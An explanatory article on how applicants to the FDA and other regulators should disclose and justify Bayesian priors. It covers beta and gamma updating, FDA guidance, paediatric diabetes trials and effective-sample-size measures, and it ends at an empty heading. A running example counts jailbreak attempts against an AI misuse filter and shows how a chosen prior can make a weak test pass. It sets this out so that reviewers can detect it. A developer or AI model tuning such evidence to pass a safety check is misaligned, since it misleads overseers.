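# Disclosing the influence of priors in Bayesian safety submissions, from drug and nuclear regulation to frontier AI safety cases

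## Bayesian safety claims and why the prior matters to a regulator

Drugs, medical devices and nuclear reactors need a regulator's permission before anyone may sell or run them. To get it, the developer or operator (the applicant) files a safety submission, which contains the documents, data and analyses meant to convince the regulator that the product is safe enough for its use. In the United States, for example, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) one application before it tests a new drug on people and another before it sells it. Much of a submission is statistics, because the applicant cannot directly observe the true rate at which a heart valve fails or a reactor pump does not start. It has to infer that rate from a limited number of patients or pump starts.

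In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before seeing the new data, then uses the data to revise those probabilities. The starting probabilities are called the prior. A reassuring result can come from the data or from the prior, and the final figure looks the same either way. This is why regulators are interested in the prior and how much it contributed to the result.

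### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The prior distribution (prior) is the set of probabilities that the analyst gives to the possible values of an unknown quantity before seeing the new data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each possible value. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every value and rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior distribution (posterior), the set of probabilities for the same values after taking the data into account.

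FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) gives a small example about the unknown rate of a serious adverse event. One possible prior favours low rates and gives a probability of about 0.38 that the rate exceeds 0.4. After one of ten patients has the event, this probability falls to about 0.04. Another analyst might start from a flat prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally probable and so gives a probability of 0.60 that the rate exceeds 0.4. The same data lower that probability to 0.03, so ten patients are enough to nearly eliminate the difference between the two analysts' results.

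The usual defence of Bayesian methods against the charge of subjectivity is that the prior has less influence as data accumulate. This is a good defence when failures are common, but it is weaker for most safety claims, because they are about rare failures.

### Two rules for updating

Bayes' theorem can require heavy computation, but two standard cases reduce to addition.

Take failures per attempt first. Each attempt fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, and the analyst observes x failures in n attempts. The likelihood is then proportional to pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, and the posterior is again a beta distribution:

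Beta(a, b) prior, x failures in n attempts → Beta(a + x, b + n − x) posterior

The beta-binomial rule adds failures to the prior's first parameter and failure-free attempts to its second. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, calls these parameters "pseudo-counts" because they enter the sum as real observations do. Their total is a simple measure of the prior's weight, or effective sample size. That weight varies widely in practice. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026), which predicts how an AI system will do on a new benchmark, uses public results to set the prior's mean but keeps the total of its parameters at two, so three observed answers outweigh the prior.

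*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), a common approach in safety applications. The posterior mean under this prior, (x + 1)/(n + 2), has an advantage over the raw fraction x/n because it is not zero when nothing has failed yet.

Other failures have no natural count of attempts. A car drives for hours, a pump runs for months, and the unknown is a rate λ per unit of time. If failures arrive independently at a constant rate, the number x in a time t follows a Poisson distribution, with a likelihood proportional to λˣ exp(−λt). The matching prior is the gamma distribution, Gamma(α, β), with a density proportional to λᵅ⁻¹ exp(−βλ). Again the exponents add:

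Gamma(α, β) prior, x failures in time t → Gamma(α + x, β + t) posterior

Here α acts as a count of earlier failures and β as a count of earlier operating hours. Nuclear plant analysts use this gamma-Poisson rule for equipment that runs continuously.

Even a prior intended to add no information can matter under this rule. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on automated driving, compares the flat prior, Gamma(1, 0), with Jeffreys' prior, Gamma(0.5, 0), which statisticians designed to let the data dominate. Both contain zero hours of earlier driving, but Jeffreys' prior puts relatively more of its density near a failure rate of zero. Suppose the claim is fewer than one failure per 1,000 hours, the required posterior probability is 95%, and no failure occurs. The claim then requires about 2,996 hours of driving under the flat prior and about 1,921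 under Jeffreys' prior, so the choice of prior alone reduces the required driving by more than a third. The paper concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving.

### One test of a misuse filter, with two verdicts

Suppose an AI developer fits a model with a misuse filter, which blocks requests for dangerous help. Testers make 1,000 attempts to get past the filter, and none succeeds. The developer claims that the breach probability p, the chance that a single attempt gets through, is below 1 in 1,000. Before the test, the developer and reviewer agreed on a success criterion that the posterior probability of the claim must be at least 95%.

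In the example, the attempts are assumed to be independent and to have the same p. This assumption favors the developer, because real attackers learn from their failures, but it keeps the likelihood fixed so that only the prior varies.

Start with the flat prior, Beta(1, 1). There were no breaches and 1,000 blocked attempts, so the posterior is Beta(1 + 0, 1 + 1,000), or Beta(1, 1001). When the first parameter is 1, the probability that p lies below a limit ε has a simple form:

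P(p < ε) = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵇ

where b is the second parameter of the posterior. With ε = 0.001 and b = 1,001 this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰¹, or about 63%. The claim fails by a wide margin. (The posterior mean, 1/1,002, does fall just under 1 in 1,000. A developer who quoted only that estimate would appear to have made its case.)

Suppose the developer instead proposes Beta(1, 4000). This prior is informative, meaning it brings in outside data or judgement. It could arise if an earlier version of the filter had blocked 3,999 attempts out of 3,999 and the developer added all of them to a flat prior at full weight. After the same test, the posterior is Beta(1, 5000), and the probability that the claim is true is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, about 99.3%.

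| Prior | Posterior after 1,000 attempts, no breach | Probability that p < 0.001 | 95% criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1001) | about 63% | not met |
| Beta(1, 4000) | Beta(1, 5000) | about 99.3% | met |

With the flat prior, the developer would need 2,994 attempts without a breach to pass, about three times as many as it ran. The second parameter of the posterior is n + 1, so the requirement is 0.999ⁿ⁺¹ ≤ 0.05. This means n + 1 must be at least log(0.05)/log(0.999), or 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995. The stopping rule in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), which uses no prior, requires log(0.05)/log(1 − ε) consecutive trials without the event, rounded up. For this limit, that is 2,995 trials, one more than with the flat prior.

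### Why rare events leave so much to the prior

The thousand attempts distinguish between the relevant hypotheses less well than the ten patients did in the adverse-event example, because the likelihoods are closer together. A filter exactly at the limit, with p = 0.001, has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 attempts without a failure, while a perfect filter is certain to do so. The clean test therefore favours the perfect filter over the borderline one by a factor of only 2.7. In the adverse-event example, one event in ten patients was nearly ten times as probable at a rate of 0.1 as at a rate of 0.4.

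If the filter's failure rate were p = 0.005, a clean run of 1,000 attempts would have a probability of only about 0.0067, as *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* reports, so the developer can fairly claim to have ruled out a filter that bad. With the flat prior, the data support a limit of about 3 in 1,000 at 95%. They do not support a limit of 1 in 1,000, so any further certainty the developer has that the rate is that low must come from another source. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 with the flat prior would take roughly 300,000 clean attempts.

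A prior can also work against the applicant. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares an ordinary beta prior with deliberately pessimistic ones. When the software had failed a few times, supporting the same claim required roughly ten times as many demands (occasions on which the software must act) under the pessimistic priors as under the beta prior. Under some of the pessimistic priors, no amount of failure-free operation after a single failure would be enough.

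### What the applicant gains and what the reviewer needs

With a Beta(1, b) prior and no breaches in n attempts on the filter, the developer passes once b + n reaches 2,995, so each unit added to b reduces the number of attempts needed by one. After 1,000 attempts, for example, a prior with b = 1,995 would be enough to pass. Skilled attackers are expensive and a delayed release may cost more, so the developer has a financial reason to prefer a large b.

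An applicant can arrive at a favourable prior without being dishonest. It usually has several sources to choose from, such as earlier versions of a product, similar products or the opinions of its own engineers, and can find reasons to use each. It only has to find the reasons for the favourable sources slightly more convincing. FDA warned device makers in 2010 that a prior built only from favourable studies creates bias, and acknowledged that different choices of prior can produce different decisions. In the same guidance, FDA presented savings as a legitimate benefit, because good prior information may justify a smaller or shorter trial.

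The prior should often influence the result. If the 3,999 earlier attempts took place, and the new filter is much like the old one, a reviewer who insisted on the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), would discard most of the evidence. The flat prior is not neutral either. Its mean is one half, so an analyst who adopts it expects, before the test, that half of attacks will get through, which few people who have worked on the filter would believe.

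So a reviewer cannot solve the problem by banning informative priors. Ji points out that conventional statistics also relies on prior information, for instance in the assumptions behind a trial's sample size, but without expressing it as a distribution; an explicit prior at least gives the two sides something to debate and test. I find this persuasive only if the reviewer gets to see the prior.

The argument holds only if the reviewer sees the prior. A figure of 99.3% is no help on its own, because a flat prior would also become Beta(1, 5000) after 4,999 clean attempts on the new filter itself, and nobody could tell from the posterior which of the two histories produced it. The reviewer needs the prior, its source and its weight, and the result that other reasonable priors would have given. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a short summary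 of the agency's newer draft guidance, recommends that applicants justify the prior and address its influence on the results.

### Rules, guidance and endorsed standards

How far a regulator can insist on such disclosure depends on the legal standing of the request. A binding rule is a statute or regulation, and an applicant who breaks it can lose the application or face a penalty. Guidance is a regulator's published advice on how to meet the rules. In FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), as in its 2010 device guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and an applicant may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. In the device guidance, FDA states that an applicant who needs its exemption to run a trial with an investigational device must submit a complete report of prior investigations, but it only recommends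 that the applicant also submit any additional information it plans to use in the prior. An industry standard comes from a professional or trade body and has no legal force of its own. A regulator can endorse one as an acceptable way to meet a given rule, sometimes with exceptions. Applicants can usually take another approach, but they then have to persuade the regulator that it is as good.

### Safety cases

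A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a convincing and intelligible case that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. This definition appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry and comes from a British defence standard. A safety case can form the core of a safety submission, or a company can write one for its own decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom formally introduced the technique for its nuclear industry in 1965. In the industries that use safety cases, the document accompanies a system from early development until decommissioning.

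Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to borrow the idea. In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through an argument that a model could not give meaningful help with cyber misuse. They found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, though trying to do so could improve the case. They also note that the top claim in such an argument is often a plain yes or no, for example that deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk.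 The misuse filter's 99.3% would be several steps below that claim in the argument, and its prior would be one step below the 99.3%.

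## Justifying a prior before the data are collected

The developer of the misuse filter reached 99.3% by using a prior based on 3,999 attempts on an earlier version. A reviewer would want to know where those attempts came from, what other test records the developer had, and whether the developer chose that prior before or after the new test. FDA describes what it wants from drug and device makers on these points in two guidance documents, published sixteen years apart.

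### What the law requires and what FDA recommends

FDA finalised its non-binding guidance for devices in February 2010. Its guidance for drugs and biological products, such as vaccines, is also non-binding and was published as a draft in January 2026. FDA said it would consider comments received by 13 March 2026 before starting work on the final version, and the draft will represent the agency's current thinking only once finalised.

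By contrast, section 812.20 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) does require a device maker to submit a report of prior investigations with its request for a trial exemption. Section 812.27, which appears in eCFR's *Report of prior investigations*, lists the contents. The company must report all earlier clinical, animal and laboratory testing of the device, list every relevant publication, adverse or supportive, and summarise any other relevant unpublished information that it holds or could reasonably obtain. It must provide copies of all adverse information, published or not, but copies of other significant publications only if FDA or the trial's ethics board asks.

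Section 812.27 does not mention priors. It requires a device maker to show FDA its unfavorable studies, but not to include them in the prior distribution. The reviewer can still compare the required report with the applicant's own list of sources and ask about any study missing from the prior.

FDA's recommendations go further than the regulation:

| Item | Device guidance (2010) | Drug and biologics draft (2026) |
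|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | Identify as many good sources as possible | Set inclusion standards first, then search systematically |
| Unfavourable evidence | Include unfavourable studies as well as favourable ones | Include evidence that casts doubt on the effect, and explain how the applicant avoided selective use |
| Excluded sources | Reasons for leaving out a study help to reveal bias | Describe each excluded source and give the reason |
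| Relevance | Similar protocol and period of data collection | Similar patients, outcomes and treatment; recent data; attention to changes in medical care |
| Amount borrowed | FDA may recommend discounting a prior that is too informative | Justify the discounting method and its settings |
| Expert opinion | "Can be problematic" in place of data | Formal elicitation may help, after consulting FDA |
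| Agreement with FDA | Discuss the prior before the study begins | Submit all relevant information at the design stage, as early as possible |

In the draft, FDA also asks why the applicant needs to borrow and whether a study without borrowing would be feasible. The filter's developer would have to explain why it stopped at 1,000 attempts when 2,994 clean attempts would have met the criterion with a flat prior. The applicant should also state how much influence the prior has, for example as an effective sample size, and plan analyses with other priors.

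### Which sources go in

The choice of sources matters when failures are rare, because one bad record can outweigh many good ones. Suppose a contractor had also made 1,000 attempts on the earlier filter and got through five times. Adding these results changes the developer's prior from Beta(1, 4000) to Beta(6, 4995), and the posterior after the clean test is Beta(6, 5995). The probability that the breach rate is below 1 in 1,000 drops from 99.3% to about 55%. A developer that left out the contractor's results could describe every attempt in its prior truthfully and still mislead the reviewer.

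The list of excluded sources is therefore as important as the list of included ones. James Travis, an FDA statistician, said in the agency's podcast on the draft that reviewers need to understand the reason for including or excluding any relevant source. Some reasons for exclusion are innocent; FDA noted in 2010, for example, that the owner of valid data may refuse access. The contractor's five breaches might also have exploited a flaw that the developer has since fixed, but then the developer should make that argument in the submission, where the reviewer can check it.

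A source must also be good enough for the decision it supports. Travis said that information meant to support approval should ideally match the quality of a phase 3 trial, the large, late-stage trial on which approvals usually depend. FDA prefers individual patient records to published averages, because analysts can use them to check how closely the old patients resemble the new ones and adjust for differences. It also considers borrowing from randomised comparisons safer than borrowing a single group's results, because the comparison relies on fewer assumptions.

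### Whether the old cases resemble the new ones

Statisticians call this resemblance exchangeability. Outcomes are exchangeable if someone shown the values without their labels could match them no better than chance. FDA gives the example of two earlier trials with adverse event rates of 0.05 and 0.07. A new trial is exchangeable with them if nobody has any information about whether its rate will fall below 0.05, between the two rates or above 0.07.

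In practice, people who know the product have to judge this. In 2010, FDA advised that clinicians should be unable to predict the direction of any difference between the old trials and the new one, and that engineers should be satisfied that design changes will not significantly alter performance. These conditions would be hard to meet for the misuse filter. Its developer presumably built the new version to be better, which is a reason to expect improved performance, but attackers have had time to study the old version, which is a reason to expect worse performance.

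An applicant that fails this test can sometimes adjust the old data. FDA describes a proposed trial in children with multiple sclerosis. Its planners modelled how the relapse rate changes with age, which made results from adults more relevant. An applicant with reliable evidence of a bias can also add a term for it to the model. A prior is easiest to justify when the old data come from the same product in the same disease. The main phase 3 analysis of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, borrowed data from an earlier Rebyota trial, and FDA approved the product in 2022.

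### How much to discount

Relevant old data may still deserve less than full weight. FDA distinguishes static discounting, which fixes the amount of borrowing in advance, from dynamic discounting, which reduces it when the new results differ from the old.

A power prior is a static method. The analyst raises the distribution built from old data to a power a, between 0 and 1, so that each old observation counts as a fraction a of a new one. The 3,999 attempts on the old filter then count as 3,999a, and the posterior after the clean test is Beta(1, 1001 + 3999a). The claim passes when the second parameter reaches 2,995, so a has to be at least 0.499. The developer and the reviewer would therefore be arguing about whether an attempt on the old filter is worth about half an attempt on the new one.

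A mixture prior combines a distribution built from old data with a less informative one. The analyst fixes the weights in advance, and the new data then shift weight towards whichever component predicted them better, which is why the prior is called dynamic. FDA notes that the weight on a source can be read as the probability that the source applies.

Mixing a prior based on old data with a flat prior gives less protection than it seems to when failures are rare. Suppose the developer puts a weight of only 1% on Beta(1, 4000), the prior based on the old data, and 99% on the flat prior. The probability of a clean test is 80% under the first component and 1 in 1,001 under the flat prior. After a clean test, the weight on the old data rises from 1% to about 89%, and the claim passes at 95.4%. The developer could concede that the old data almost certainly do not apply, and still pass because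 of them. This happens because the expected attack success rate under the flat prior is 50%, which makes a clean test very unlikely. A reviewer therefore needs a justification for both components as well as for the weight.

A hierarchical prior treats the rates in different studies as draws from a common distribution, and borrows more when the studies agree. It needs several studies to estimate how much the rates vary. FDA warned in 2010 that one earlier study and one new study may provide little information about this variation, so the applicant may have to supply a fairly precise prior for it. The filter has only one earlier version, so its developer would largely be assuming the variation, which determines how much is borrowed.

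### Expert opinion

The data seldom settle the choice of power or weight, so someone has to make it. FDA's position on using experts has changed since 2010, when it objected on practical grounds to priors based on opinion instead of data. Advisory panel members might disagree with the opinions, which could delay or jeopardise approval. The 2026 draft lists expert guidelines and consensus opinions among the possible sources for a prior. It adds that, in some cases, a formal elicitation exercise may help reflect how far experts agree on the level of borrowing. Before the exercise, the applicant should consult FDA on its scope and usefulness and fix the procedure.

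Nuclear risk analysts sometimes ask experts for a failure rate. Asking experts how relevant some data are can decide the outcome just as easily, though it sounds like a more modest request. If experts valued an old attempt on the filter at 0.4 of a new one, the claim would fail at 92.6%, while at 0.6 it would pass at 96.7%. Few people could defend one of those values over the other with much confidence, so the reviewer should see the spread of the experts' answers as well as the average.

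### Why the prior has to come first

An applicant who has seen the results can choose a prior that gives the verdict it wants. Suppose ten of the 1,000 attempts on the new filter had succeeded, ten times the claimed limit. With the prior Beta(1, 16000), the posterior would be Beta(11, 16990), and the probability that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000 would still be about 95.1%. To justify that prior, the developer would only need to find a reason to count 15,999 old attempts.

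A hostile reviewer could do the same in reverse. A clean run of 2,994 attempts just passes with the flat prior. If the reviewer adds one imaginary breach to that prior, making it Beta(2, 1), the probability falls to 80%. The calculation is correct in both cases, and it wouldn't show that someone had picked the prior to get the answer they wanted.

FDA therefore recommends that device makers agree on the prior and the model with the agency before the trial, if necessary at a formal agreement meeting. A later change to either "may imperil the scientific validity" of the results. The agency also advises against switching between a Bayesian and a conventional analysis once a trial has started. An advisory panel may still question a prior that FDA's staff have accepted, so the applicant should be ready to defend it.

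Even when the prior is fixed early, the applicant usually knows the old results when it builds the prior, so it can still choose the old studies it likes. FDA suggests in the draft that it can help to settle the borrowing method before knowing the results of the trials that will supply the data, which is possible when those trials are still running. For published studies, the main safeguards are inclusion standards written by the applicant before its search and a full account of what it left out.

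### Two diabetes drugs for children

Applicants most often propose informative priors for children's medicines and rare diseases. For a children's drug, there are often large adult trials but few young patients to enrol. Regulators, including FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), agree common guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Under ICH's definition, which FDA quotes, paediatric extrapolation depends on the assumption that the course of the disease and the expected response to the drug are "sufficiently similar" in children and the reference group, usually adults. FDA refers applicants to ICH's E11A guideline of December 2024 for the extrapolation concept and plan, which set out the case for similarity and the evidence still to collect. That plan should inform any decision to treat data from adults and adolescents as equally relevant.

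In the DINAMO trial, for example, Boehringer Ingelheim randomised 158 children and adolescents with type 2 diabetes to empagliflozin, linagliptin or placebo. The main outcome was the change after 26 weeks in HbA1c, a percentage measure of average blood sugar. According to FDA's *Statistical Review and Evaluation* of linagliptin, the company had planned for a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. FDA doubted this figure in November 2021, and the standard deviation was 1.65 in a check that did not reveal the treatment groups. The company declined to enrol more patients. FDA accepted that, but asked for a supplementary Bayesian analysis that borrowed from earlier data.

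The company borrowed from adult data through models of how each drug moves through the body and affects blood sugar, which were built primarily on that data (Tartakovsky and Nock, 2023). It ran these models on the DINAMO patients' characteristics at the start of the trial to predict the effect in that group (Sailer and Nock, 2025). The disease progresses differently in children, but FDA's review team accepted the adult information as relevant because it judged the underlying biology similar enough to justify borrowing.

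That did not justify giving the adult data full weight. FDA explains in the draft that undiscounted adult results would already meet the usual success criteria before any child enrolled, and would often overwhelm the children's data whatever those data showed. In DINAMO, HbA1c rose in both groups, but by 0.34 points less on linagliptin than on placebo, with a standard error of about 0.33. Suppose, with invented figures, that adult trials had found a 0.6-point advantage over placebo, with a standard error of 0.05. If both distributions are normal, each source's weight is one over its squared standard error, which is 400 for the adults and about 9 for the children. The combined estimate is a 0.59-point advantage. If the children on linagliptin had instead done half a point worse than those on placebo, the combined estimate would still be a 0.58-point advantage, many standard errors from zero.

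To fix this, FDA suggests centring the prior on a benefit similar to the adults' and making it wider. If the adult standard error in this example is increased to 0.33, the adult and children's data count equally. Combining this prior with the children's actual result gives an estimated reduction of 0.47 and a probability of benefit of about 98%. If the children's result had been half a point worse than placebo, the probability would be about 58%, so the children's data could now change the conclusion.

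The company discounted the model's prediction with a mixture prior. In *Bayesian borrowing for pediatric extrapolation*, slides that EMA hosts, Sailer and Tartakovsky give the less informative component as much information as one patient. Experts from the trial's steering committee helped to set the weight on the model's prediction at 0.65 for both drugs. Tartakovsky and Nock report that the company fixed this weight and the prior variances in advance. The trial had already begun by then, since it started in April 2018 and FDA raised its concern more than three years later. The choices still count as made in advance because the company did not yet know the results by treatment group.

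For empagliflozin, the prior did not affect the verdict. FDA's *Statistical Review and Evaluation* of the drug reports a reduction of 0.84 points against placebo without any borrowing (95% interval 0.19 to 1.50), and FDA approved it for children aged 10 and older. The linagliptin trial, by contrast, failed without borrowing. The company ran its Bayesian analysis with two priors, the second of which came from two paediatric studies of sitagliptin, another drug in the same class.

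| Linagliptin analysis | Change in HbA1c against placebo (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DINAMO alone | −0.34 | −0.99 to 0.30 |
| With the prior from the company's models | −0.51 | −0.92 to −0.05 |
| With the prior from sitagliptin in children | −0.28 | −0.69 to 0.09 |

The failed comparison became evidence of benefit under the model-based prior but not under the sitagliptin prior. FDA considered the sitagliptin analysis more reliable, noting that its result held when the weight on the prior changed. It concluded that the trial had not shown that linagliptin works in children. The company had asked only to add the study's results to the label, without claiming effectiveness.

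Either source would have looked reasonable in a protocol. One covered the right drug but mostly in adults, and the other covered children taking a different drug. If the company had submitted only the model-based analysis, FDA would have received a favourable result from a prior with a documented source, a discount and settings fixed in advance. An applicant with two defensible sources should therefore report the results from both, and say before the trial which result will count.

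## Effective sample size as a measure of prior influence

A reviewer can't tell from a description of the two priors' different sources how much each prior in the linagliptin analysis counted relative to the data from the children in the trial. Effective sample size (ESS) puts a prior on the same scale as the data. In its 2026 draft, FDA defines ESS as the information in a distribution, expressed as an equivalent number of patients in the target population. For the misuse filter, ESS is measured in attempts on the new version.

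Statisticians have several ways of converting a prior into an effective sample size. When a test has produced no failures, the results for the same prior can differ by tens of thousands of attempts.

### Counting the prior's observations

The simplest method works for a beta prior. Write m for a + b. As *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* sets out, Beta(a, b) has mean p = a/m and variance p(1 − p)/(m + 1). For a given mean, m alone determines how narrow the distribution is. Each new attempt adds one to m under the beta-binomial rule, so a prior with total m counts as m observations:

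ESS of Beta(a, b) = a + b

The developer's prior, Beta(1, 4000), has an ESS of 4,001 attempts, 3,999 from the old filter and two from the flat prior.

ESS measures a prior's weight but not its direction. Beta(21, 3980) also has an ESS of 4,001, but its mean is about five breaches per 1,000 attempts. After the clean test, the claim has almost no chance of being true under this prior, compared with 99.3% under Beta(1, 4000). This is one reason to report the prior's mean next to its ESS, and FDA lists both among the measures that applicants have used.

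### FDA's 2010 formula

Many priors are not beta distributions and have no parameters to add up. For device trials, FDA suggested in 2010 a formula that needs only the variance of the posterior:

ESS = n × V1/V2

Here n is the number of patients in the new trial. V1 is the variance of the unknown quantity without borrowing, which the analyst computes with a noninformative prior, and V2 is its variance with the proposed prior. This ESS counts the trial and the prior together, so ESS − n is the number of patients "borrowed".

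The formula relies on the fact that doubling the number of patients roughly halves the variance of an average. A prior that halves the variance therefore adds about as much information as a second trial of the same size. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have an adverse event, and the prior is Beta(10, 90), whose mean is also 10%. V1/V2 is then about 2.09, so the ESS is 209 and the trial has borrowed 109 patients. The simple count gives 100, which is close enough for most purposes.

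For the misuse filter, the two methods disagree badly. Without borrowing, the posterior is Beta(1, 1001), with a variance of about 9.94 × 10⁻⁷. With the developer's prior, it is Beta(1, 5000), with a variance of about 4.00 × 10⁻⁸. The ratio of the variances is 24.87, so the ESS is about 24,870 attempts. By this measure, the developer has borrowed about 23,870 attempts, although it has only 3,999 old ones.

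The gap arises because there were no breaches. The variance of a beta distribution depends on both its total and its mean, and the old attempts change both. They make the total about five times as large, which divides the variance by about five. They also reduce the estimated breach rate to about a fifth, because they add attempts but no breaches. For small rates the variance is nearly proportional to the rate, so this divides it by about five again. With no breaches, the variance is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of attempts, while the formula assumes it is inversely proportional to the number itself.

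If the developer adds the contractor's results, which include five breaches, the prior becomes Beta(6, 4995) and its count rises from 4,001 to 5,001. But the number borrowed under the 2010 formula falls from about 23,870 to about 4,970, because the five breaches raise the estimated rate and with it the variance. A reviewer who looked only at the formula would think the developer was borrowing much less, when it had added data.

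The result also depends on the noninformative prior used to compute V1, which FDA does not specify. The figures above use the flat prior. With the same data and proposed prior, switching to Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5) for a probability, roughly halves V1 and lowers the number borrowed to about 11,470.

### When borrowing is too much

FDA told device makers that a prior may be too informative, and may need changing, if it borrows more patients than the trial itself includes. The agency gave this as an example and said it decides case by case what counts as too informative. It also recommended that the new trial supply a minimum amount of information so that reviewers can check whether the prior was appropriate.

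The invented figures for the children's diabetes trial illustrate the marker in a case where the methods agree. At full weight, the adult data would have counted as about 44 times as many patients as were in the trial. The wider prior reduced the borrowing to exactly the size of the trial, the most the marker allows.

The filter's developer borrowed more than its 1,000 attempts by either method. It could respond by discounting the old data and testing more, but how much more depends on which definition of effective sample size the reviewer uses. With a Beta(1, b) prior and no breaches, the claim requires b + n to reach 2,995. If the reviewer applies the marker to the simple count, the developer needs at least 1,498 new attempts, about half the total. If the reviewer uses the 2010 formula with a flat prior for V1, the developer needs 2,117, which is more than 600 additional attempts.

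A developer and a reviewer should therefore agree on the prior and the definition of effective sample size before the test. For a beta prior, the simple count is the better choice when failures are rare, because a reviewer can trace it to actual attempts.

### The methods cited in the 2026 draft

In its 2026 draft, FDA says that statisticians have proposed several methods based on different summary measures and cites three papers, but it doesn't prescribe a formula. The oldest paper, by Donald Malec (2001), is about combining data from a small number of binomial experiments. Combining the filter's test results is a problem of this type, with one old test and one new one, each of which counts breaches.

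Satoshi Morita, Peter Thall and Peter Müller (2008) define a prior's effective sample size (ESS) by asking how much data it would take to turn a nearly uninformative prior into the one the applicant proposes. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* describes a procedure in which the analyst makes a weak copy of the proposed prior by giving it a very large variance, then adds imaginary observations to the copy. The ESS is the number of observations needed to make the copy as informative as the original.

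Information here means Fisher information, which measures how sharply a distribution or likelihood curves. The sharper the curve, the more strongly it counts against values close to its peak. For a beta prior, the weak copy could be Beta(a/c, b/c) with a very large c. If failures occur among the imaginary observations at the prior's mean rate, the copy matches the original's information after almost exactly a + b observations. The filter's prior is again equivalent to 4,001 attempts.

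*Enhancing interpretability for Bayesian basket trial designs by effective sample size* describes a general form of this matching idea in which the user chooses how to measure the distance between the two distributions, such as by difference in variance, curvature or relative entropy. The choice can matter when no number of observations makes the two distributions identical.

The third paper cited in the draft is by Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues, who proposed a test that any definition of ESS should pass. According to *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019), which appeared in a journal in 2020, a prior worth 50 patients should on average become a posterior worth 150 after 100 more patients. In symbols:

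average ESS of the posterior after N observations = ESS of the prior + N

The average is over the data that the prior predicts. The paper calls this property predictive consistency and shows that the methods then in use lack it. Those methods could also give surprisingly different answers outside the simple cases where prior and posterior belong to the same family.

The remedy in the paper is the expected local-information-ratio ESS. *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies* gives the formula as an average over the prior:

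ESS = E[ i(p) / i_F(p) ]

The numerator i(p) is the curvature of the prior's log density at p, with its sign reversed. The denominator i_F(p) is the Fisher information in one observation. The ratio is the number of observations that would match the prior's curvature at p. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* notes that this ESS equals the variance-ratio ESS for normal data with a normal prior.

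For Beta(a, b), the ratio inside the average works out as

(a − 1)(1 − p)/p + (b − 1)p/(1 − p)

When a is greater than 1, the first term averages to b and the second to a, so the ESS is a + b as before. But in the developer's prior a is exactly 1, so the first term is zero for every p and the second averages to 1. The prior built from 3,999 attempts therefore has an ESS of 1, whereas Beta(1.001, 4000), which is almost the same distribution, has an ESS of 4,001. The method fails here because the density of Beta(1, 4000) is highest at zero, the edge of the possible range, so it has no interior peak whose curvature the method can measure.

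The problem disappears if the analyst works with the log-odds of a breach, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of p. The ESS is then a + b for every beta prior. Analysts often use log-odds for other reasons, so two analysts could apply the same method to the same prior, and one could report an ESS of 4,001 attempts while the other reports an ESS of one attempt.

Predictive consistency would not reveal the mistake. If the prior has an ESS of 1, the posterior ESS stays at 1 when there are no breaches and jumps to the full count when there is even one. The average over both possibilities is exactly 1 + N, as the criterion requires. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) proves a related result for models with many parameters: a method is consistent if it counts a distribution's degrees of freedom and subtracts any fixed constant. The criterion constrains how an ESS grows as data arrive, but not where it starts.

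| Method | Attempts contributed by Beta(1, 4000) |
|---|---|
| Simple count, a + b | 4,001 |
| Morita, Thall and Müller | 4,001 |
| Local information ratio, on the log-odds | 4,001 |
| Local information ratio, on the breach probability | 1 |
| Expected information matched to the prior's variance, on the log-odds | about 2,430 |
| FDA's 2010 formula, flat prior for V1 | about 23,870 |
| FDA's 2010 formula, Jeffreys' prior for V1 | about 11,470 |

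The figure of 2,430 comes from the variant that *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* uses for its own priors. This variant defines the effective sample size as the sample size whose expected information equals one over the prior's variance.

Readers can't interpret an ESS without knowing how it was calculated. The method's name may not be enough, because the same name can refer to different calculations. *Incorporating historical control information in ANCOVA models using the meta‐analytic‐predictive approach* uses a "variance ratio" that differs from FDA's. Its ratio compares the prior's variance with what that variance would be if the old studies did not differ from one another. The applicant should give the formula, the scale and any noninformative prior used in the calculation.

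### What FDA asks applicants to report

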